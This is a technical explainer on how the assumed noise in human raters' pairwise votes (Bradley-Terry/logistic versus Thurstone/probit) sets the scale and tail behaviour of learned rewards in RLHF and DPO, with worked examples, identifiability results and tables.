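# How assumed rater noise shapes the scale and extrapolation of learned rewards

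## From raters' comparisons to a reward number

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments about which responses are better. Raters read a prompt and two responses and choose one. From many such choices, developers train a reward model, a second network that gives each response to a prompt a single number, the reward r. They then adjust the language model to produce responses with higher rewards.

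Raters disagree with one another and with their own earlier votes. To turn those votes into a number, developers have to assume something about how raters err. The usual assumption is the logistic model, also called Bradley-Terry. Lambert (2026) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most preference tuning of language models uses it. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed the model in the 1920s to rate chess players. An equally old model from psychology uses the normal distribution instead, and the two models produce different rewards from the same votes.

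### One comparison

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A rater compares two models' answers to the question of who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and suggests checking a recent source. The rater prefers GPT-4's answer.

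That choice shows that the rater preferred the second answer, but not whether they found it slightly better or far better. We can estimate the size of the preference only by repeating the comparison. If 99 raters in 100 made the same choice, the two answers would seem far apart, and if 55 did, they would seem close together.

Random utility models make this idea exact. They give each response a reward and suppose that a rater perceives that reward with some random error. The perceived value is the latent utility U:

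U₁ = r₁ + e₁ and U₂ = r₂ + e₂

The rater picks whichever response has the higher utility at that moment, so response 1 wins whenever e₂ − e₁ is smaller than the reward gap, r₁ − r₂. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't affect the choice, because the gap stays the same. The probability that response 1 wins at a given gap depends on the distribution of the noise difference e₂ − e₁, which developers have to assume.

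The word "noise" covers both inconsistency within one rater and differences between raters. The economist Daniel McFadden noted in a survey of choice models, *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), that one person whose utilities fluctuate from occasion to occasion is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but different utilities, from which the experimenter draws one at random. This equivalence let economists keep assuming that consumers are rational, but it complicates reward modeling because the "error" in pooled votes may be real differences in what raters value. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) separates the two in its model by giving every annotator a separate utility function and adding noise to it. The standard training method it analyzes still fits one reward to everyone's pooled choices.

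### Gaussian noise and Thurstone's model

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had people compare things like lifted weights, shades of gray and specimens of handwriting. The same observer would give different verdicts on the same pair on different occasions. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, concluded that the excellence a person perceives in a specimen fluctuates around a most common value, and took the fluctuations to be normal (Gaussian). If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations for the two specimens and ρ is the correlation between their fluctuations, the law reads:

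r₁ − r₂ = x · √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

Here x is the point on the standard normal curve where the area to the left equals the observed share of votes. It is 0 for a 50% share and about 1 for an 84% share.

In full generality the equation has no solution, because every new pair brings a new correlation and the unknowns always outnumber the observations. Thurstone listed five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. Case V, the simplest, sets the correlation to zero and gives every specimen the same standard deviation s. The difference between two independent Gaussian errors is then Gaussian too, with standard deviation √2 · s, and so

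P(1 preferred to 2) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / (√2 · s))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is the Thurstonian or probit model in its common form. Thurstone himself thought it fit for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a version with unequal spreads to be more useful.

For a single observer, Thurstone used the normal curve to define the psychological scale as whatever spacing of the specimens makes the fluctuations normal. He added that one could test this definition by checking whether the spacing stays the same from one specimen to another. For a group of judges who each see a pair once, normality is instead an assumption about people. Thurstone called it safe as long as the group was not "split in some curious way". Reward models nearly always use one-time judgments from groups, on topics where such splits are common.

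### Gumbel noise and the logistic model

The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many random draws. If each response's noise is Gumbel with scale s, the probability that U₁ falls below some value u is exp(−a₁e^(−u/s)), where a₁ = e^(r₁/s), and likewise for U₂. To find how often response 1 wins, take each possible value u of its utility, multiply its density there by the probability that U₂ lies below u, and add up over all u. In the product the two exponentials merge into a single one containing a₁ + a₂. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, write out the integral, which comes to

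P(1 preferred to 2) = a₁ / (a₁ + a₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)/s))

The right-hand side is the logistic curve, usually written σ((r₁ − r₂)/s).

Several people reached this formula without mentioning Gumbel noise. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that adding options to a menu should not change the relative odds of choosing between two already on it. According to Train's textbook chapter *Logit* (2003), A. Marley later showed that Gumbel noise leads to the formula, and McFadden proved the converse in 1974, that the formula implies Gumbel noise. (McFadden's survey calls the distribution "Weibull", a name now used for a different distribution.) The converse concerns independent errors and choices from menus of any size. For pairs alone, a weaker condition is enough, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic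 Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model by assuming only that the difference between the two responses follows a logistic distribution with its scale set to 1.

Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh that the noise in a person's judgment depends on how the mind combines many small stimuli into a sensation. If the mind averages the stimuli, the sensation is approximately Gaussian, which gives Thurstone's model. If it registers only the strongest one, the sensation follows an extreme-value distribution, in most ordinary cases the Gumbel, which gives the logistic (Bradley-Terry) model. This hardly settles which model better describes someone comparing two long chatbot answers, and convenience has probably had more influence on the choice. Hamilton recalls a stranger at a conference asking why anyone would choose Bradley-Terry over Thurstone,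 and giving a vague reply about analytic niceness and simplicity. In practice, Hamilton and colleagues note, the two fitted models usually look very similar and differ mainly in the tails, where raters are close to unanimous.

### The general form, and noise that varies

Both models are instances of one formula:

P(1 preferred to 2) = F((r₁ − r₂) / s)

F is the link function, a rising curve that equals one half when the gap is zero, and s is the noise scale. A larger s makes choices more random for the same reward gap. The formula depends only on the ratio of the gap to s, so the two can't be estimated separately from votes alone. McFadden's survey allows F to be any cumulative distribution function and mentions two further options, the Cauchy and the uniform.

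The formula cannot fit preferences that run in a circle, whatever F is. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) give the example of rock-paper-scissors in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Each option beats one rival and loses to the other, so no set of scores can reproduce the results.

Noise is homoscedastic if s is the same for every comparison, and heteroscedastic if it differs between raters, prompts or responses. Thurstone gave a small example of heteroscedastic noise in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, another 1927 paper. Judges compare three specimens, A, B and C. The spread of opinion about B is 1.5 times that about A, and the spread about C is 1.5 times that about B. B lies above A by one standard deviation of A, and C lies above B by one standard deviation of B. In both comparisons 71% of judgments favor the better specimen, even though the distance from B to C is 1.5 times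 the distance from A to B. Anyone who assumed equal noise would wrongly infer from the percentages that the two distances were equal.

Thurstone worked on this problem for years, and in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932) he proposed a criterion for deciding from the data whether to allow unequal spreads. Recent work on language models has revived the idea. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a logistic model in which each prompt has its own noise scale, reasoning that some prompts are less clear than others. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) goes back to Gaussian noise and gives each response its own mean and standard deviation.

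### Fitting the reward model

A reward model usually starts life as a language model. Developers add a small output layer that produces one number, run both responses of a comparison through the network, and compare the two scores. They then adjust the network so that the choices raters actually made become as probable as possible under the assumed curve, a procedure called maximum likelihood. With s set to 1, the loss for one comparison is

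−log F(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

which for the logistic curve equals log(1 + e^(−gap)). Liu and colleagues point out that if the reward is a linear function of the network's internal features, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 1 − σ(gap), the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. This magnitude is one half at a gap of zero and about 0.02 at a gap of 4 in the right direction, so comparisons that the model already gets right by a wide margin have little effect on training.

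Suppose that 75 out of 100 raters prefer response 1, and that the network is free to set the gap g for this pair. The average loss, −0.75 log F(g) − 0.25 log(1 − F(g)), is smallest where F(g) = 0.75, so the fitted gap is the value at which the assumed curve reaches 75%. For the logistic curve, that is log(0.75/0.25) = log 3, or 1.10. The normal curve reaches 75% at 0.67, measured in standard deviations of the noise difference. In units of each response's own standard deviation, which Thurstone used in Case V, the same gap is 0.67 × 1.4142 = 0.95. Thurstone remarked that Edward Thorndike, who had built scales of handwriting quality, used the other unit, the standard deviation of the difference.

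Much of the difference between 1.10 and 0.67 comes from the units. Standard logistic noise has a standard deviation of 1.81, so a gap of 1.10 is 0.61 standard deviations of the noise difference, compared with 0.67 under the Gaussian assumption. Even in these common units, the size of the gap varies by about a tenth depending on which curve the developer picked.

Real datasets also have far fewer comparisons per prompt than the example, often only one, as Khorasani and colleagues note. A single comparison can't show a rate like 75%, so the network has to estimate it from choices on similar prompts.

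### Putting the reward to use

Once trained, the reward model takes the raters' place. Developers rarely let the language model chase its scores without restraint, because the scores are only an estimate. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model, or policy, gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref is the policy before this stage of training, the objective is to maximize

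average reward − λ · KL(π, π_ref)

where λ sets the price of moving away. The best policy has a closed form. For a given prompt the objective is the sum over responses of π(y) · [r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another must bring no gain, which requires r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to be the same for every response. Solving for π gives

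π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ)

Training thus multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(gap/λ). Because the gap is in the exponent, modest differences in reward scale become very large differences in behavior. The table applies the formula to the 75% pair with λ = 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Assumed noise and unit of reward | Gap at 75% agreement | Factor by which the odds grow at λ = 0.1 |
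|---|---|---|
| Logistic, s = 1 | 1.10 | about 59,000 |
| Gaussian, each response's standard deviation = 1 | 0.95 | about 13,900 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation of the difference = 1 | 0.67 | about 850 |

A developer would remove most of this spread by rescaling λ along with the rewards instead of copying it from someone else's recipe.

Best-of-n sampling is less sensitive to the noise assumption. An unchanged language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Only the order of the rewards matters, so doubling them all has no effect. That assumption makes a difference only if it changes which response has the highest reward.

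Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It runs the formula for the best policy backwards: if π is the best policy for some reward, that reward must be λ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in any gap between two responses to the same prompt. Write Δ for what remains after dividing by λ, the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The raters' choices then have probability F(λΔ/s), and developers can train the policy on them directly with the loss

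−log F(βΔ), where β = λ/s

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, spells out this last identity, which the usual presentation hides by setting s to 1. β is the strength of the KL penalty divided by the assumed noise scale, though most practitioners think of it as the strength alone. Anyone who picks a β is therefore also assuming something about how noisy the raters are. The standard method uses the logistic curve for F, but the same construction works with Thurstone's.

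Three questions remain open. How much of a learned reward's scale comes from the raters, and how much from the noise that the developer assumed? What happens to the reward for rare behaviors, such as a dangerous answer that raters hardly ever saw or always rejected? Few or no votes constrain the reward there, so the shape of the curve determines the rest. And can a wrong assumption about noise cause overoptimization, the stage at which pushing the learned reward higher lowers the true reward?

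## Mathematical results on scale: what comparisons leave undetermined

Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely under the model. Comparisons identify only the reward gap divided by the noise scale, so even developers who knew every preference probability exactly couldn't determine either one separately.

### Why s = 1 is a choice of unit

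In the general formula P = F((r₁ − r₂)/s), the link function F is known and strictly increasing. If we multiply every reward and s by a positive number k, k cancels and every probability stays the same. So we can't use the votes to tell the original rewards from the rescaled ones.

Rescaling is also the only freedom left, apart from adding a constant to all rewards. Suppose that two solutions, (r, s) and (r′, s′), give the same probability for every compared pair. A strictly increasing F has an inverse, so equal probabilities require equal arguments:

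(r′₁ − r′₂)/s′ = (r₁ − r₂)/s

Every gap in the second solution is therefore s′/s times the corresponding gap in the first. Setting s = 1 picks one member of this family, much as a surveyor picks meters over feet. (If F is unknown too, the votes leave more than a unit open.)

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) illustrates the point with simulated raters. Doubling a rater's noise scale, s, has the same effect as halving every reward gap, so a rater who ranked a pair correctly 90% of the time would then do so 75% of the time. A developer who observes 75% agreement could explain it by a gap of 2.20 with s = 2 or a gap of 1.10 with s = 1.

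Other conventions are possible. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalizing models, describes a person's reward as a weighted sum of several component rewards. Sufficiently varied comparisons identify each weight divided by s. Instead of setting s to 1, the method requires the weights to sum to 1. If the identified ratios are 3 and 1, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25 and s becomes 0.25. This value of s comes from the convention and doesn't measure how consistently the person chooses, since caring twice as much about every component would produce the same choice probabilities as choosing with half the noise.

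The results above assume unlimited votes. When votes are limited, noisier raters make the reward harder to learn because each vote carries less information. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that distinguishing a gap of δ from a gap of −δ takes on the order of s²/δ² votes, where s is the noise scale, so doubling s roughly quadruples the number needed. In a small simulated environment, the reward-repair method of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* performed just as well when the noise scale rose from 1.0 to 1.1, but worse when it doubled.

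### Scales that differ by prompt, rater or response

Raters almost always compare responses to the same prompt. So if each prompt x has its own noise scale s(x), we can multiply s(x) and the rewards on that prompt by a separate factor k(x) without changing any choice probability, as Khorasani and colleagues note. The rewards on each prompt therefore have their own unit, and we can't tell from the votes whether a gap on a coding question is larger than a gap on a medical one. A standard reward model nevertheless puts both on one scale. If the noise differs between prompts, the gaps it outputs are multiples of the noise on each prompt.

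If every rater has a separate reward function, each again has a separate unit. But if raters A and B share one reward function and the dataset records who cast each vote, their relative noise is identified. On any pair with a nonzero gap, F⁻¹(P) equals gap/s_A for rater A and gap/s_B for rater B, and dividing the first by the second gives s_B/s_A. Only the common unit remains undetermined. The assumption of a shared reward is essential, because a rater whose votes lie near 50% may be careless or may care less about the difference. Economists have long disagreed about this ambiguity between scale and taste.

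A variance for each response leaves even more undetermined. In the Gaussian version, the probability that response 1 wins is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that multiplying the reward function and the standard deviation function by the same positive constant leaves every preference probability unchanged. A proportionally larger standard deviation can therefore offset a larger reward scale.

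With few responses per prompt, there are further ways to make that trade. A prompt with n responses has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and so at most that many probabilities. The unknowns are n rewards and n standard deviations, or 2n − 2 numbers after we fix the zero and the unit. Two responses give one probability for two unknowns, and three responses give three probabilities for four. The counts first match at four responses, with six of each. Most prompts in preference datasets have two responses, so any apparent success in estimating a separate variance for each response has to come from assumptions, built into the network's architecture, about how similar responses behave.

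### Two raters, one careful and one erratic

Suppose two prompts each have a pair of responses whose true reward gap is 2. A careful rater with s = 1 judges the first pair, and an erratic rater with s = 4 judges the second. Under the logistic model, the careful rater prefers the better response with probability σ(2), or 88%, and the erratic rater does so with probability σ(0.5), or 62%. A reward model fitted with s = 1 for both raters learns gaps of 2 and 0.5.

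The fourfold difference comes entirely from the raters, but it still affects the language model. With a KL coefficient of λ = 0.1, as in the earlier illustration, the best policy multiplies the odds of the better response by e²⁰ (about 485 million) on the first prompt and by e⁵ (about 148) on the second.

Now suppose that the two raters judge every pair equally often and developers pool their votes without recording who cast them. The raters value the responses identically and differ only in their noise, unlike the annotators in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. The pooled agreement rate is the average of the two raters' rates, and the learned gap is the input at which the standard logistic curve equals that average.

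| True gap | Careful rater (s = 1) | Erratic rater (s = 4) | Pooled | Learned gap | True gap ÷ learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 56.2% | 64.7% | 0.60 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 67.9% | 81.6% | 1.49 | 2.02 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 73.1% | 85.7% | 1.79 | 2.24 |

True gaps of 1 and 4 become about 0.60 and 1.79, so their ratio is about 3 instead of 4. If pooling only changed the unit, the last column would be constant. It rises because the average of two logistic curves with different scales is not itself a logistic curve. Once the gap reaches 3, the careful rater is almost always right, so further increases in agreement come mostly from the erratic rater.

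No choice of rewards fits the whole table. Take three responses to one prompt with true rewards 0, 1 and 4. The gaps of 1 and 3 between neighbors add up to the gap of 4 between the extremes, so the learned gaps must add up too. But the table gives 0.60 and 1.49 for the smaller gaps, which sum to 2.09, and 1.79 for the largest. Xing proves that, in the logistic model, one reward per response can reproduce the choice probabilities exactly if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. In practice, the learned rewards are a compromise that fits none of the three pairs exactly.

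### Noise that differs between pairs can reverse a ranking

The pooled raters at least get the order right, because they always agree more when the true gap is larger. The order can be wrong when the noise depends on which two responses are compared.

Xing's reason to expect such dependence comes from economic models of "rational inattention", in which a person acquires information only as far as it is worth its cost. The log odds of a choice then equal the difference in payoff divided by the marginal cost of information, plus a term for the person's default leaning. The marginal cost takes the place of s, and it is low when one response is gibberish and high when one contains a subtle factual error. A vote split near 50% may therefore mean that two responses are about equally good, or that they differ a lot in a way that is hard to notice. Xing uses this model to motivate comparison-specific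 noise but doesn't derive the noise from it in full generality.

In an example modeled on Xing's, responses A, B and C have true rewards 2, 1 and 0. The noise scale is 10 for A against B, 20 for A against C, and 2 for B against C. The better response wins a majority in every pair. A gets 52.5% of the votes against both B and C, and B gets 62.2% against C. If each pair receives equally many votes, setting the derivative of the logistic likelihood to zero shows that the fitted rewards must reproduce each response's win rate summed over its two pairs. These sums are 105.0% for A, 109.7% for B and 85.3% for C, so the reward model ranks B above A.

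Collecting more votes wouldn't help, because these percentages are already exact. A more flexible model could fit them, but Xing proves that comparison probabilities alone aren't enough to separate reward from attention and default leanings, so many different rewards are compatible with the same votes.

### Restoring the scale with two quality thresholds

A rater who judges a single response against an absolute standard, such as "acceptable" or "good", provides information that comparisons lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* adds two such judgments, which it calls anchors. It assumes two fixed thresholds t₁ < t₂ on the reward scale and asks whether the latent utility of a response exceeds each one. If a response has mean reward r and standard deviation s, the probability of exceeding threshold k is

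qₖ = Φ((r − tₖ)/s)

Write zₖ for Φ⁻¹(qₖ), the point on the normal curve that corresponds to the observed rate. This gives two equations, r − t₁ = s·z₁ and r − t₂ = s·z₂. Subtracting the second from the first removes r:

s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂), and then r = t₁ + s·z₁

For instance, if "acceptable" is at 0 and "good" is at 2, a response that reaches "acceptable" in 84% of judgments and "good" in 50% has z₁ of about 1 and z₂ of 0, so s = 2 and r = 2. A response that reaches "acceptable" in 98% of judgments and "good" in 50% has z₁ of about 2 and z₂ of 0, so s = 1 and again r = 2. Direct comparisons between the two would split evenly and would not show that their spreads differ.

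A single threshold would fix the zero of the scale but not its unit. If we stretch all rewards away from t₁ by a factor k and multiply every standard deviation by k, the comparison probabilities and q₁ stay the same. The distance to a second threshold fixes the unit.

That distance is still a convention, since nobody observes that "good" lies exactly 2 above "acceptable". But the thresholds add a unit that is the same across prompts and responses, as long as raters' standards are also the same. If raters demand more of a "good" poem than of a "good" email, the unit for poems again differs from the unit for emails.

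The placement of the thresholds affects how well the method works with limited data. With log s as the second unknown, the Jacobian determinant of the two probabilities, which measures how strongly they respond to changes in r and s, is

φ(z₁) · φ(z₂) · (t₂ − t₁)/s²

where φ is the normal density. Thresholds that lie close together make the last factor small, because the two judgments become nearly redundant. Extreme thresholds make φ small, because almost every response falls on the same side. In simulations with known rewards and variances, a model trained with both thresholds recovered the two functions better than a Gaussian model trained on comparisons alone. It kept its lead even after random corruption of 40% of the threshold labels.

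The language-model experiments in the same paper replaced human standards with labels from an external reward model or language-model judges, setting the thresholds at fixed quantiles of their scores. The unit therefore depends on the spread of those scores, and the estimated s need not measure how much human raters vary. The earlier *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also used three quality labels, "bad", "normal" and "good". It trained a model to place most of a response's probability within the range of ratings assigned to its label. This ties the model's scores to a common quality scale but doesn't separately identify a Gaussian mean and variance.

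### Restoring the scale with known margins

Some datasets also record how strongly a rater preferred the chosen response, often on a scale from 1 to 3. Khorasani and colleagues convert this strength into a margin m, an amount of reward by which the preferred response should win. They subtract the margin from the reward gap and divide by the prompt's noise scale, which gives each comparison a score

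v = (r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m)/s

Doubling both the rewards and s now changes v, because m stays fixed. But this helps determine the scale only if the rewards can't shift to compensate.

By their theorem, the scores and margins for a set of comparisons on one prompt determine s and all the compared reward gaps if and only if we cannot assign a number h to each response so that every margin equals h(preferred) − h(rejected). If such numbers exist, then for any positive k, replacing s by k·s and r by k·r + (1 − k)·h leaves v unchanged. The new reward gap is k times the old gap plus (1 − k)·m, so subtracting m gives k times the old numerator, and this factor of k cancels the one in k·s.

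For the converse, suppose that (r, s) and (r′, s′) give the same scores, and let k = s′/s. Then each gap in r′ equals k times the gap in r plus (1 − k)·m. If k differs from 1, each gap in h = (r′ − k·r)/(1 − k) equals m, which the condition rules out. So k must be 1, and the two solutions agree.

Let three responses a, b and c have true rewards 4, 2 and 0, and let s = 2. Raters prefer a to b, b to c, and a to c, each with a margin of 1, so the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the rewards and leaves −(1 + 1 − 1)/s. This equals 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.5, so s = 2. If the margin for a over c were 2, the margins would cancel as well, and s would remain unknown because the differences between h = 2, 1, 0 would reproduce the margins. A single comparison between two different responses can never identify s, because some h always reproduces one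 margin, but two comparisons of the same pair can identify it if their margins differ.

Khorasani and colleagues found that prompts almost never meet the condition in the training data from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public collections of human preferences. Leaving aside two records that compare a response with itself, none of the 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2 met it, and only 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3 did. Even for those 12, the theorem wouldn't apply directly, because it starts from known scores and the dataset contains only individual choices and strength labels.

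For this reason their training method fits one network that predicts the scale from features of the prompt, rather than estimating each prompt's scale separately. It keeps the scale between ½ and 2 and sets the geometric mean to 1. They don't claim that the fitted scale is the raters' true noise, and they prove that it can reflect variation in response length instead. In their construction, two prompts have identical margins and the same average response length, but lengths vary more on one of them. Fitting the scale to whole-response log-probabilities gives that prompt a larger scale, though nothing about the raters differs. Dividing the log-probabilities by response length removes the effect.

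Thresholds and margins both fix the scale by introducing a distance in reward units that doesn't scale with the noise. A strength label of 3 ("much better") can do this only if it represents the same difference in reward on every prompt, which comparisons can't test.

### The same ambiguity in DPO

In DPO the coefficient β = λ/s combines the penalty λ with the noise scale s. The raters' choices have probability F(βΔ), where Δ is the change in the log odds between the two responses relative to the reference policy, so the likelihood depends on λ and s only through β. A developer who sets β to 0.1 may be assuming a penalty of 0.1 and raters with s = 1, or a penalty of 0.4 and raters with s = 4, and the training run is the same either way. Kruzhilov concludes that DPO's likelihood doesn't identify λ and s separately unless something else fixes the units of reward.

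If the true gap is g and the raters' actual noise scale is s, the fitted log-odds change is g/(s·β), while the intended change is g/λ. A developer who wrongly assumes unit noise sets β = λ and gets g/(s·λ), which is the intended change divided by s. In the example with two prompts and a true gap of 2, the intended change at λ = 0.1 is 20 on both prompts. The target under DPO with β = 0.1 is 20 on the carefully judged prompt but only 5 on the other, which would need β = 0.025 to reach 20.

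### When a wrong scale is harmless

Some theorems support the view that a wrong value of s doesn't matter if s is only a unit. They come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an agent's behavior instead of from comparisons. Work in this field often assumes Boltzmann rationality, meaning that in each state the agent takes an action with probability proportional to exp(value/s), where the value includes later rewards and s is called the temperature. With two actions and no later rewards, this is the logistic model.

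Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the behavioral model still let the learned reward rank all policies correctly. For the Boltzmann model, the only such error is a wrong temperature, which multiplies the reward function, and therefore the expected reward of every policy, by the same positive constant. The true temperature may even depend on the agent's reward function, as long as it is the same in every state.

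A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures how far the learned reward is from the true one. A wrong temperature again causes no error, but an arbitrarily small mistake about how the agent discounts future rewards can cause a very large one. The paper's distance measure rescales both reward functions to the same length before comparing them, so a wrong overall scale doesn't count as an error. This is reasonable if only the ranking of policies matters.

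For language models, whether it matters depends on how developers use the reward. Best-of-n sampling is unaffected, as noted earlier. With a KL penalty, dividing all rewards by k and also dividing λ by k gives

average reward/k − (λ/k) · KL = (1/k) · (average reward − λ · KL)

and the same policy maximizes both sides. A developer who tries several values of λ and picks the one that produces the best model will thus correct a wrong global scale without noticing it. One who copies λ from a project with noisier or more consistent raters won't, and the trained policy will move too far or not far enough.

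If the scale varies by prompt, this defense breaks down. A prompt is a state, and Skalse and Abate require one temperature for all states. Return to the prompts with noise scales 1 and 4, and suppose that they are equally common. A change to the language model lowers the true reward by 1 on the first prompt and raises it by 2 on the second, for an average gain of 0.5. The learned reward shows a loss of 1 and a gain of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.25. It ranks the two policies the wrong way round. (A wrong constant added to all rewards on a prompt would do no harm, since every policy faces the same prompts.)

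Skalse and Abate also prove a weaker result, that the Boltzmann model finds the right optimal policies whenever the agent takes every action with nonzero probability and takes the best ones most often. Similarly, if noise varies only between prompts, the best response to each prompt still gets the highest learned reward. Identifying the best response would be enough if training had no KL penalty and always reached the optimum.

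With a penalty, no single λ corrects the error on both prompts. The fitted gaps of 2 and 0.5 change the log-odds by 2/λ and 0.5/λ, so the first change is four times the second for any λ. Lowering λ until the policy moves far enough on the second prompt makes it move four times as far as it should on the first.

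## Mathematical results on extrapolation: near-unanimous and rare comparisons

Setting the noise scale to 1 fixes the unit of reward but not the shape of the link function. The shape matters most where raters almost always agree or where nobody voted, as is usual for comparisons with dangerous answers.

### From agreement rates to reward gaps

The table converts agreement rates into gaps under three link functions. The logistic curve has s = 1, and the other two are scaled so that all three give the same gap at 75% agreement. For the normal curve, this means multiplying the standard normal quantile by 1.63. The third curve comes from the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails and is one of the options in McFadden's survey.

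| Agreement | Logistic | Normal (probit) | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.09 | 3.38 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.79 | 35.0 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 5.03 | 350 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 6.06 | 3,497 |

At 90% rater agreement, the logistic curve implies a reward gap 5% larger than the normal curve does. At 99.99% agreement, the gap is 52% larger. A policy trained with a KL penalty exponentiates the gap implied by whichever curve the developer chose.

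Let ε be the share of votes that dissent. The logistic gap is log((1 − ε)/ε), which is close to log(1/ε) when ε is small, so every tenfold fall in dissent adds about 2.30. Under the normal curve, the area beyond x standard deviations shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2). Setting that equal to ε gives x ≈ √(2 log(1/ε)), so the normal gap grows much more slowly. This approximation is crude at these values, giving 4.29 for ε = 0.0001 when the exact quantile is 3.72. In the table, successive tenfold falls in dissent from the 90% row add 1.70, 1.24 and 1.02 to the normal gap. The Cauchy tail has an area of about 1/(πx), so a tenfold fall in dissent multiplies the gap by ten.

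### Chained comparisons

Most pairs of responses never receive a vote. A reward model still gives them a gap, which it infers from other comparisons. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, write out the rule for any link function F:

P(A beats C) = F( F⁻¹(P(A beats B)) + F⁻¹(P(B beats C)) )

Suppose that A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time. Under the logistic model, the odds multiply, so A beats C at odds of 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1, and C wins about once in 9,800 comparisons. Under the probit model, the two quantiles of about 2.33 add up to about 4.65, so C wins about once in 610,000 comparisons. Under the Cauchy model, C wins about once in 200.

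This reverses the order in the table. The logistic model puts A and C 9.19 apart and the probit model only 7.58, in the same units, yet the probit model predicts about 60 times less dissent. Both results come from the normal curve's thin tails. A small gap is enough to explain 99% agreement, and adding a second gap of the same size removes almost all the remaining dissent. If each gap alone leaves dissent ε, the two together leave about ε² under the logistic curve and ε/2 under the Cauchy. Under the normal curve, they leave ε raised to a power that is about 2.9 at ε = 0.01 and approaches 4 as ε shrinks.

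So neither model is more cautious in general. The logistic model infers a larger gap between a dangerous answer and a good one when raters compared the two directly. If raters compared the dangerous answer only with a mediocre one, the probit model predicts fewer votes for the dangerous answer against the good one.

### Two good responses judged through a bad one

A chain of comparisons can also link two responses through a worse one. Suppose response i beats a bad response k in 99% of votes, j beats k in 98%, and nobody compared i with j. The logistic model gives i odds of 99/49 over j, or a 67% chance of winning.

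Xu and Kankanhalli use these numbers to show that such a prediction is fragile. They change the learned 0.99 by 1% of its value in either direction, to 0.9999 or 0.9801, as might happen with a different random seed. The prediction for i against j then becomes 99.5% or 50%. They print 0.96 for the first case, and 0.95 elsewhere, but their formula gives 0.995, so the effect is larger than they report. Under the probit model, the same changes move the prediction from 61% to 95% or 50%.

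This happens because the link function is nearly flat where agreement is high, so a tiny change in probability corresponds to a large change in the gap. The slope of one prediction with respect to the other is F′(gap between i and j) / F′(gap between i and k). In this example, it is about 22 for the logistic curve and 14 for the normal. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the slope can be arbitrarily large for smooth, symmetric link functions that flatten out in the tails, as all the usual ones do.

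How often this happens depends on how often predictions are extreme. If the two known probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, Xu and Kankanhalli's formula for the logistic model would give a slope above 2 in 7% of cases and above 10 in 0.3%. But trained reward models often give extreme predictions. Xu and Kankanhalli ran two public reward models on 8,552 comparisons from a test set released by Anthropic and converted the score gaps into probabilities with the standard logistic curve. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward assigned a probability of at least 99% to the response raters had chosen in 21% of pairs, and a smaller model from the OpenAssistant project did so in 2%.

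The same counts suggest that the Nemotron model's scores are too far apart for these raters. In 1,184 pairs it gave the chosen response a probability below 5%, so at least 26% of its predictions made with 95% confidence or more were wrong, when no more than 5% should have been. These raters may choose more randomly than s = 1 assumes, or they may value different things from the people whose judgments trained the model.

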